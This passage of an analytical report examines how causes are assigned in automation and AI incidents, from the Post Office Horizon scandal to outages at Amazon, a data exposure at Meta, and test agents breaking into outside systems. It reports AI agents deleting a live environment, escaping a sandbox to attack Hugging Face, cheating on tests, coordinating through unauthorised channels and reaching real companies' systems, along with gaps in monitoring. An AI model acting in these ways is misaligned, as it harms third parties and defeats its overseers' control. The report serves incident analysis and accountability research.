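When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office required the sub-postmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Kahn and colleagues point out how unlikely it was that hundreds of sub-postmasters were involved in theft and fraud, which was the alternative to a software fault. In the terms used for testing over-reliance, the contrary information was the pattern across branches, which the Post Office could see but an individual sub-postmaster could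 not.

English law made the error harder to expose. Until 2000, prosecutors who used computer records as evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants therefore needed evidence that Horizon was wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have supplied it.

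Three official processes have since examined the affair:

- In 2019, the High Court found in a civil case that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that the early version of the system was not reliable.
- In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose the problems it knew about, and that these prosecutions were an abuse of the court's process.
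- The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. The volume deals mainly with the effects on sub-postmasters and with compensation, and leaves the detailed account of the causes for later.

The findings in Williams's first volume limit how far over-reliance can explain the scandal. He concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. Employees who believed the figures may have shown automation bias, but any who knew about the errors and kept quiet were concealing them, which better training in how to question software would not have prevented.

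It is up to lawmakers to change the presumption that computers work correctly. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change how criminal courts treat computer evidence. A new rule could also affect AI outputs, because a prosecutor who relies on an AI system's record raises the same question of who must prove that the system worked.

### How the standards of cause compare

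In medicine, there appears to be no completed, publicly available safety investigation of a hospital AI tool that harmed a patient, with findings on both the tool and the clinician who checked it. Hospital investigators can therefore draw on experiments with clinicians, but they have no precedent for weighing a tool's error against a missed check in a real case.

The precedents from other fields used these standards:

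| Body and case | Question it had to answer | Standard of cause or responsibility | Place of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, Williston and Mountain View | What caused the crash, and what could prevent another? | Probable cause and contributing factors, with no finding of fault or liability | Part of the probable cause |
| NTSB, Tempe | The same | The same | Not named; Uber's lack of measures against complacency is a contributing factor |
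| Arizona criminal court, Tempe | Did the operator commit an offence? | Reckless creation of a serious risk, established by a guilty plea; no need to show that it caused the death | Not part of the offence |
| British board of inquiry, Patriot | Why did the battery shoot down the Tornado? | Several contributing factors | Not named, though the board noted that crews learned to trust the system |
| US federal court, *Mata v. Avianca* | Did the lawyers breach their duties to the court? | No reasonable inquiry, plus bad faith | Explains the conduct but does not excuse it |
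| Court of Appeal, Horizon | Should the convictions stand? | Whether the conviction was unsafe, including through abuse of process | Not a legal test; the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose was decisive |
| Horizon Inquiry | What happened, and who knew? | The chairman's findings of fact, with no power to determine civil or criminal liability | Institutional, and mixed with concealment |

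## What technology companies report about their own incidents

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents inside technology companies comes from the companies themselves or from employees who spoke anonymously to reporters. A company can choose which records to publish, and readers cannot judge what an unnamed employee saw or why they spoke.

In most of the cases below, the company had built the AI system it was using. It therefore held most of the records and spoke as both developer and deployer.

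### Amazon's December outage

In mid-December 2025, an outage hit a cost-tracking service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, had caused it. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", not AI.

Some details come from Amazon and others only from unnamed people who spoke to the newspaper. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and The Decoder summarise both sides:

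| | Amazon's account | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A "brief" interruption of one service in one of 39 regions | A 13-hour outage |
| Kiro's part | It was a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" |
| Cause | A misconfigured role gave a staff member "broader permissions than expected" | Engineers let the agent work without intervening |
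| Other incidents | The claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false" | At least one more outage, involving another Amazon AI tool |

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and Gizmodo reports that two people normally have to approve its changes. The argument for "user error" is that if the role had been given the right permissions, the deletion would have needed approval and someone would probably have refused it.

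The OECD's incident monitor instead describes the tool's autonomous actions as "central to the events" in its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*. On this account, there would have been no outage if Kiro had chosen another repair. If the unnamed sources are right, both descriptions pass the but-for test. The entry is not independent evidence, because its text is AI-generated from news coverage and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

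The monitor also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized". In Amazon's account, the permissions allowed them, and the problem was that they should not have.

### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon also wrote that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". If "the same issue" means the misconfigured role, the statement is true but proves little, since anyone using that role would have had the same permissions. If it means the outage, Amazon needs to show how often other tools, or engineers working by hand, would have used those permissions destructively.

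Suppose engineers repair 10,000 similar faults by hand and wrongly delete a live system once, while an AI agent with the same excessive permissions does the same work and makes that mistake 20 times. Then 19 of the agent's 20 deletions, or 95 per cent, would not have happened by hand. If the agent also made the mistake only once, Amazon would be right to call the AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon has not published such figures.

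It could produce some by running Kiro on the same task 100 times in a copy of the system, with the same role, and asking engineers to fix the same fault without Kiro. A conventional script would be a poor comparison because it deletes a system only if someone wrote or selected that command, whereas an agent can generate the command during the task without anyone having considered it.

The term "user error" also does not identify who made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role, and "broader permissions than expected" suggests that someone misunderstood what it allowed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that one engineer, or an agent with that engineer's permissions, could previously change at least some of them without a second person's approval.

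To decide whether the engineer over-relied on Kiro, an investigator would need to know how it had performed on similar tasks and what the engineer expected. An engineer who knew that Kiro could act alone and did not watch it has a weaker defence than one who was waiting for an approval request that never came because a safeguard was missing. The investigator should also ask whether management influenced the decision to use Kiro for this job, since Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and was tracking adoption.

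### Advice from an outdated wiki

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail website had had four high-severity incidents in a week. One locked shoppers out of the checkout and other functions for six hours. Amazon confirmed "a few" outages and said only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

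In the same statement, Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error by an engineering team and systems that let the error spread too far. But if the engineer made the change because the tool recommended it, correct advice would probably have prevented the incident. The outdated page, the tool's advice, the engineer's decision and the lack of a limit on the damage could all be causes.

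Amazon never uses the word "over-reliance", but its account contains two of its elements: the output was wrong and a person acted on it. That is not enough to establish over-reliance, because the statement leaves out:

- **The tool's reliability.** The statement gives no error rate for the tool's advice and does not describe the change the engineer made.
- **What the engineer could see.** The screen may or may not have identified the wiki page and its date. A newer page may have existed that would have exposed the error.
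- **What other engineers would have done.** Amazon offers no comparator, such as colleagues who received similar advice.
- **The engineer's knowledge and working conditions.** Amazon has not said whether it had warned staff that the tool used old pages, or how much time the engineer had.

Amazon did not identify the outage involved, so how much harm the advice did is also unclear. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon attributed the six-hour failure to a faulty code deployment, though press coverage has tended to link it to the advice.

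### The deleted reference

An internal document for an Amazon meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which had viewed both versions. Fortune (2026) cites CNBC for the deletion, so two news organisations with access to internal documents reported it.

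Amazon disputes that AI caused the outages. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the meeting was a routine weekly review. These statements do not contradict the original draft. An engineer who changes a setting on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Amazon's statement about code also covers only the few outages discussed at the meeting, while the draft covered several months.

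The deletion has at least two plausible explanations. The writer may have checked the incidents and found that AI had little to do with them, or a manager may have wanted to remove an embarrassing cause. To find out why, an investigator would need the document's edit history, the name of the person who made the change and the incident reports behind the original sentence. The deletion justifies asking for those reports, but it does not show what they contain.

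Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in a note that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. If the note is authentic, it is better evidence of an organisational cause than the deleted phrase, because it describes missing safeguards.

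Tom's Hardware also reported that Amazon now requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary by a fellow at the business school, nevertheless presents the extra reviews as fact. Later summaries can omit the dispute, so the company's statement and the original reporting are safer sources for anyone using the case as a precedent.

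### The data exposure at Meta

Meta acknowledged that faulty guidance from an internal AI agent led an engineer to expose sensitive company and user data to other employees in March 2026, according to Knowles (2026) in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*. The exposure lasted about two hours and triggered a high-severity internal alert. Meta said the data did not leave the company.

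The Information, the news outlet that first reported the incident, gave other details. According to ITPro's summary of that report, *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the colleague's permission. The engineer then followed the advice.

Knowles instead describes a routine query to an internal agent, in which case the engineer would have known the answer came from AI. On a forum where colleagues answer each other's questions, an engineer might mistake an AI answer for a colleague's considered opinion unless it was clearly labeled. An investigator would therefore need the original thread, including any label and the engineer's replies.

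The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* includes the employee's action and marks the details as alleged. The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, attributes the exposure to a "rogue AI agent" and leaves out the engineer who carried out the advice. A reader could easily conclude that the agent changed the access settings itself.

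The agent's failure to ask permission before posting may not have been a cause of the exposure. Asking would have given the colleague a chance to catch the error, but the colleague might have found the answer plausible and posted it anyway. Meta could test this by showing the same answer to several engineers with similar experience and asking whether they would post it.

The public accounts show only that the advice was wrong and that someone followed it. They do not establish the claim in ITPro's headline that the engineer "trusted" the advice. The evidence in Amazon's March case is the same and has the same gaps.

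### OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI has published far more than Amazon or Meta about the causes of an incident. In July 2026, during tests of its models' hacking ability, AI agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in a detailed technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It named causes in the models, the tests and its own procedures:

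- **Model behaviour.** Agents tried to pass the tests by cheating, seldom gave up, communicated through unauthorised channels and adopted goals from one another. Training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct.
- **Impossible tasks.** None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks.
- **Missing safeguards.** OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections it uses for customers, and its monitors for reasoning traces did not cover them.
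- **Weak containment.** Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a software service that they could reach from the test environment.
- **Slow response.** Staff saw warning signs weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not escalate them effectively.

The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This makes the unsolved tasks a strong candidate for a contributing factor in the break-in, though it doesn't prove that removing them would have prevented it.

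OpenAI also tested how its models would behave under different conditions, which neither Amazon nor Meta appears to have done in public. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when models had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This suggests that the models' behaviour depended heavily on conditions that OpenAI's staff controlled, but not which of the changed conditions mattered most. OpenAI's technical report describes similar experiments as preliminary.

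OpenAI wrote that the monitoring system in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim needs caution because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve how well its monitors recognised this kind of behaviour. If the August system included those improvements, the test was easier than detecting the behaviour during the incident would have been. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had received an earlier alert in June without stopping the tests.

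### What METR's review adds

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another. It found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

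METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a main reason was that they were trying to find solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most had already obtained an answer by cheating, and their reasoning traces show that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

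OpenAI's summary contains much of the same evidence, so it differs mostly in emphasis, but the difference matters for prevention. Keeping the answers off the internet might have removed the agents' motive if they were looking for solutions, but it would probably have done little if they were trying to understand the scorer.

The terms of the review limit METR's findings about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could redact non-public information. The review excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents during training. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. The two reports' agreement on the agents' behaviour therefore does not corroborate OpenAI's account of what its employees knew or decided.

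METR discloses other limits. It took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 of them. It also knew that a critical report might discourage other developers from inviting outside researchers. It says this influenced judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. This creates a risk of over-reliance in the investigation itself, so findings that people checked against the original transcripts deserve more weight.

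METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations with much deeper access. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour disappears, which would test a suspected cause directly.

### The argument that people failed

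Some critics think explanations based on the models' behaviour miss the main cause. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says the incident is about OpenAI's "lack of responsibility". She argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented it, and that attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

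OpenAI's technical report supports part of her argument. Many test runs shared a login for an internal service, the monitors did not cover these tests, and the tests resumed two days after staff discovered a serious compromise. OpenAI could have changed any of these without a better-behaved model. Her claim that ordinary practice would have "perfectly prevented" the incident goes further than the evidence, because the agents also used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about.

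Khlaaf's claim about who benefits is also only partly convincing. OpenAI's account is hardly good publicity, because the company admits weaknesses in its response and reports significant costs and delays to its research. Platformer, a technology newsletter, dismisses the stronger claim that the attack was a marketing stunt, pointing out that OpenAI lost control of its models and took days to notice.

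A failure of oversight may have contributed to the model error. OpenAI says that some of the agents had been trained while the first message board and unintended internet access were available, and that this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. If staff had stopped the training when a team noticed the activity in late May, the model might have learned less of the behaviour that appeared in July. An analysis that divides the harm between "model" and "people" as if they were independent causes would miss this connection.

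### Whether OpenAI's staff over-relied

OpenAI does not describe its employees as over-reliant, but its timeline contains several occasions when they might have been:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not necessary.
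- **4 to 6 July.** The internal service failed. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control, took the service offline and added new protections.
- **7 July.** The hacking tests resumed. Agents regained access to the internet the next day.
- **19 and 20 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July.

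The strongest evidence of over-reliance concerns the isolated environment. By 27 June, staff had evidence that the agents were not fully contained, but they let the test continue. After the July outage, they restarted the tests with new protections that lasted about a day. Both decisions are consistent with over-reliance on technical barriers.

There are other explanations. The on-call staff may have thought the activity was part of the exercise, since a test of hacking ability produces hacking. They may also have lacked the authority to stop the test or not known about the incident in May. OpenAI says that in July the leaders in charge of the response did not know the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although responders had identified a board a week earlier. That looks like a failure to pass on information, which could have misled even a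 cautious leader.

The reasoning-trace monitors were not running during these tests, so staff could not have over-relied on their alerts. Staff might have assumed that the monitors were on, or taken the absence of alerts between 8 and 19 July as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission. OpenAI's reports do not show whether anyone did either.

Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, came close to diagnosing over-reliance. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI had mistakenly relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, even though the risk could change as the model worked. He said this a month before OpenAI published its findings, which show that the company ran a very capable model with reduced safeguards, but not that anyone did so because they trusted the model's intentions.

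Most of the missing evidence is about people, so an investigator would want to ask the on-call staff what they thought the agents could reach, who could stop a test and what the consequences of stopping it would have been. For comparison, the investigator could show the June alert to security teams at other companies, without telling them what happened later, and see how many would have stopped the test.

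OpenAI's wording shows why hindsight matters here. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says they "should have", which admits a failure to meet a standard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both quoted the "could have" wording. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so its account of the human decisions is unfinished.

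### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

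That figure does not measure how often Claude would attack a real target if it could. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model encountered a real target, and that number may be much smaller.

The environment belonged to Irregular, a company that runs security tests for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner for leaving the environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the models were only trying to complete their assigned tasks and never attempted to escape.

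OpenAI's agents had to get past barriers, while Anthropic's models used a connection that should have been closed. "Misconfiguration" therefore explains more fully how Anthropic's models reached the internet than it would for OpenAI's agents. It does not explain why Anthropic's models continued once they were attacking a real organisation. In one of the three incidents, the model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Investigators should ask why that model did not notice sooner, and what information the other models had.

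The misunderstanding itself may not involve over-reliance on automation. If each company assumed the other had closed the connection, they relied too much on each other. But Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed old runs, so nobody had been watching closely enough to catch them at the time. Anthropic would have to explain whether it expected a person, a program or its partner to detect such an event.

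Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two such disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. A company that has disclosed no incident may still have had one, since Anthropic began to look only after a competitor's incident became public.

### Who gains from each label

Short labels such as "user error" can be accurate and still favour whoever chooses them. Each one highlights a single cause and makes other questions easier to avoid:

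| Label | Who may benefit | Question it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| User error | The tool's maker, and the managers who set permissions and targets | Why could one mistake do so much damage? |
| Rogue agent | The people who deployed the agent or followed its advice | Who gave it access, and who acted on its output? |
| Misaligned model | Managers responsible for containment and response | Why did the tests continue after the warnings? |
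| Misconfiguration | The model's developer | Why did the model exploit the mistake? |

Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. The unnamed employees may also have reasons to blame the tool, particularly if they resented pressure to use it. These motives are grounds for checking both claims, but they don't make either one false. Focusing on the engineer also risks turning that person into a moral crumple zone, although Amazon did not name anyone.

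OpenAI also faces legal pressure. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general had asked the company for more details of the incident and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. This pressure gives OpenAI good reason to choose its words carefully, which makes its decision to publish the phrase "should have" notable.

Outside observers also simplify the causes of incidents. Two days after the company admitted its involvement, Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) quoted the head of an AI governance network, who blamed the way organisations oversee AI. A month later, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) summed up the technical report in its title by naming only one of several causes. People who sell or advise on governance or incident response are likely to notice failures in their own area first.

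### What blameless review can do

In a blameless review, investigators assume that people generally acted reasonably on the information they had, and do not use their accounts to punish them. The purpose is to learn things that staff would otherwise hide, for example that nobody on a team checks the AI tool's advice.

Anthropic invoked this practice when it wrote that many factors had contributed to its incidents, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to plan repairs, because each company fixes what it controls without waiting for the other to admit fault, but it does not establish what caused the incidents. A full review would still establish what Anthropic and Irregular each believed about the internet connection, and why neither checked.

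Amazon has its own review procedure, called Correction of Error, and says that teams examine incidents together to learn from them. A blameless review can record that an engineer followed bad advice, as long as the reviewers also ask why following it seemed reasonable. The phrase "user error" in a press statement does not explain why. Amazon may have answered that question in its internal reviews, but it has not published them.

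Blameless review can also protect managers who ignored repeated warnings, since a report that attributes everything to "the system" may spare them questions they ought to answer. One solution is for the safety review to protect what staff disclose, while a separate body with its own evidence decides whether anyone breached a duty. In the OpenAI case, the attorneys general can investigate whether anyone did so without relying on the company's internal interviews.

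Many businesses have not settled who should answer for an AI mistake even before one happens. In 2026, researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania asked more than 1,000 business leaders who was responsible when an AI agent makes a consequential error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, they answered as follows:

| Who is responsible | Share of respondents |
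|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

About three-quarters of respondents placed responsibility within the company that uses the agent, but they split almost evenly over where in the company it lies. The survey measured opinions about responsibility rather than the causes of real incidents, but it suggests a problem for oversight. An employee who thinks the risk team has approved an agent may check its outputs less, while the risk team may assume that the employee is checking every output.

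An investigator should ask for any document written before the incident that assigned someone to check the AI system's work. If there was none, it is hard to show that a particular person failed to check it, and the missing assignment may itself be a root cause.

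## How often incident databases record over-reliance

Published estimates put over-reliance at 2 to 11 per cent of the entries in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses. Correcting the higher figure for labelling errors could roughly double it. The estimates differ largely because researchers defined and labelled over-reliance differently. None measures how often people over-rely on AI at work, because the database contains only events that someone noticed and reported.

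### From press report to causal label

In September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed incident 1695, which involved an AI scribe, a tool that transcribes medical appointments. Australia's ABC had reported that the scribe falsely recorded a patient as using illegal drugs. Such an event goes through three steps before it is counted in statistics about causes, and facts an investigator needs can be lost at each step.

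1. **A journalist reports the event.** The ABC's headline was "Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated". It identifies the tool's error but not whether anyone had to check the record. If a journalist does not ask about the check, nobody can recover that information from the article later.
2. **Editors turn the report into an entry.** As Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, contributors submit reports, volunteer editors review them, and the database groups reports about the same incident. In January 2025 it had 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports, or about five each. The editors' title for incident 1695 adds the word "reportedly", but the scribe is still the only one in it that does anything.
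3. **A person or a language model assigns a label.** Some classifiers read the full reports, and others only the entry's title and description. A classifier that sees only the title of incident 1695 would probably record a model error, even if a doctor had approved the note without reading it.

The wording of press reports can also influence the causal label. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses the language model Claude to classify the database's entries. Mylius found that commentary in the reports contributed to wrong severity ratings, so the tool rates severity in a separate step without it. The tool assigns causes in the first step, from the full reports, so a headline that blames the AI could affect the cause it assigns. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry on Amazon's Kiro outage could be affected in the same way.

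### The count of 147 entries

Ibrahim and colleagues made the most direct attempt to count over-reliance. They gave three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same instructions and the title and description of each of 1,339 entries. They counted an entry as over-reliance only if all three models classified it that way. The criterion fit 147 entries, or 11 per cent.

The instructions covered cases in which people followed AI recommendations without critically evaluating them, became inattentive because they trusted the automation, or deferred to the AI when they should have intervened. The instructions excluded plain AI errors, privacy violations and scams in which someone used AI to deceive a victim.

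To check the labels, one of the researchers coded 100 entries by hand without seeing the models' votes. The published rates imply these results:

| | Researcher: over-reliance | Researcher: not over-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: over-reliance | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Models: not over-reliance | 11 | 52 | 63 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The models and the researcher agreed on 78 entries. Precision, the share of the models' positive labels that the researcher confirmed, was 26 out of 37, or 0.703. Recall, the share of the researcher's positive labels that the models found, was also 0.703. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.528 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters because two coders who each label 37 per cent of entries at random would still agree about 53 per cent of the time. (Burnham's criticism of the HFACS figures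 concerned the same kind of inflated agreement.)

The equal numbers of false positives and missed cases might suggest that the errors cancel out and 11 per cent is about right. They cancel in the sample, but not in the whole database, where entries without the label are far more common. The models rejected 1,192 entries, so each of the 11 missed cases in the sample represents about 19 entries in the database. The corrected total is:

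147 × 26/37 + 1,192 × 11/63 ≈ 103 + 208 = 311

This estimate puts over-reliance at 23 per cent of the 1,339 entries, about twice the published share. On this estimate, the models found only a third of the entries that the researcher would have labelled as over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the published rates.

The estimate is also fragile because the paper's description of its sample conflicts with its table of results. According to the description, the researchers drew 50 entries that the models had labelled as over-reliance and 50 that they had not, but the table gives the models a positive rate of 37 per cent. If the sample was split evenly, no whole numbers fit both the published accuracy and the researcher's 37 positive labels. The nearest combinations would give an estimate of about 190 to 215 entries, or 14 to 16 per cent.

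Even if the table is correct, 63 entries are a small basis for judging 1,192. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of missed cases gives a total of about 220 to 445 entries, or 17 to 33 per cent. This range does not account for mistakes by the researcher, and a second person might have coded many of the entries differently.

Requiring three models to agree did not prevent false positives. The models worked from the same instructions and the same short text, and two of them came from OpenAI, so they could easily make the same mistake. Requiring unanimity also meant counting every disagreement as a "no". *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents, mostly about security, and kept the cases where the models disagreed as a separate group. Doing the same for over-reliance would show how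 many entries are ambiguous.

Even accurate labels would not establish over-reliance, because a title and description seldom show whether contrary information was available in time or whether another person in the same position would have caught the error. Under the instructions, cases where an organisation used AI as the only decision-maker when human judgement was needed also counted, though there may have been nobody checking the output who could over-rely on it. The 147 entries are therefore events that look like over-reliance in a short summary.

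### How other schemes code human causes

Other researchers have classified the same database using broader schemes. Rao and colleagues used seven categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks compiled from research. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Hoffmann sorted entries by how the harm came about. The AI Incident Database publishes Mylius's automatic labels, which use the MIT repository's causes and categories. It also has its own taxonomy of goals, methods and failures (GMF).

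| Scheme | Entries | Where a failed check would go | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,339 | Over-reliance, yes or no | 147 (11%) |
| Rao and colleagues | 869 | "Overreliance and human agency", if that is the best fit | 2% |
| Hoffmann | Random sample of 200 | "Failures of human oversight", alongside other mechanisms | AI failures are the most common mechanism, in 89 incidents |
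| MIT causes, in the AI Incident Database | 988 | No separate field | Main cause: AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| MIT categories, in the AI Incident Database | 988 | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | At most 40 in the whole human-computer interaction category (arithmetic) |

Rao and colleagues' percentages for the seven categories add up to 100, so each incident has only one category. This is partly why their figure of 2 per cent is low. If a lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented, the incident fits both misinformation and over-reliance but counts towards only one of them. Rao and colleagues suggest that risks like over-reliance may be early signs of problems that take longer to appear. That may be true, but a one-category rule would produce a low figure even if over-reliance were common.

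In the MIT repository's list of causes, "human" includes choosing poor training data, designing a system to do harm and using a system improperly, so a fraudster and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis could have the same label. The label "AI" is not reliable evidence of a malfunction either. The database lists 416 incidents as intentional but only 289 with a main cause other than AI, so at least 127 are labelled as both intentional and mainly caused by AI. Many of these may be deepfakes, which work as their makers intended.

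The 699 entries therefore do not show that the model, rather than the person checking it, was at fault in 71 per cent of incidents.

The MIT category "overreliance and unsafe use" includes emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it. A neighbouring category covers people who delegate key decisions to AI. An incident in which a clerk approves a wrong output could fit either category, or the one for unreliable systems. The database publishes counts for only the five largest of its seven broad categories, which contain 948 of the 988 entries. If each entry has one broad category, at most 40 entries remain for the other two, one of which includes both the overreliance and delegation categories.

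GMF, a taxonomy that Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor maintain for analysing the causes of AI failures, links a system's purpose to its technical method and that method's likely failures. None of these three parts covers a person's failure to check the output. The earlier annotations by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) record the type of incident, the kind of harm and the sector, among other things, but none of these three fields identifies a failed check either.

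Hoffmann's scheme is better suited to incidents that involve both a model error and an oversight failure, because it allows several mechanisms for one incident. One of her examples is an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Voice-recognition software checked recordings of the test for people who had paid someone else to take it, and flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the testing company declared a result invalid, but they agreed that more than half of the flagged tests were invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. Anyone classifying this incident under a scheme with one cause per incident would have to choose between the software and the reviewers.

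The category "failures of human oversight" still combines different reasons for a failed check. Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably influenced the test reviewers. She also uses the category for doctors who follow an opioid risk score partly because they fear losing their licences if they seem to prescribe too much. Some of those doctors may distrust the score but follow it anyway.

People also describe the same events differently. Hoffmann discusses at least 11 wrongful arrests as AI failures "caused by faulty facial recognition technology". In the title of a similar list published in 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union attributes the arrests to "police reliance" on the technology. Each arrest required a wrong match and a police decision to act on it, so an accurate label would include both.

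The MIT labels also need more validation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents classified by a language model, and warns that no systematic validation study is complete. According to another page by the Initiative, the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the supporting article has not been published. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20 per cent of incidents. Judging severity is a different task from judging cause, so this figure does not show how often the causal labels are wrong.

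### What never reaches the database

Editors can only add events that become public. Hoffmann notes that the database over-represents incidents that attract attention or relate to current debates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that databases based on news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. News outlets are likely to report a fatal car crash but not a clerk's approval of a slightly wrong invoice.

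CSET's annotations in the AI Incident Database are also spread unevenly across sectors, including 82 incidents in information and communication, 28 in transport and storage, and 15 in health and social work. Much of the experimental evidence on over-reliance comes from medicine. The low number for health is weak evidence that clinicians over-rely less than other people, because a patient or journalist may never learn that an AI tool influenced a medical decision.

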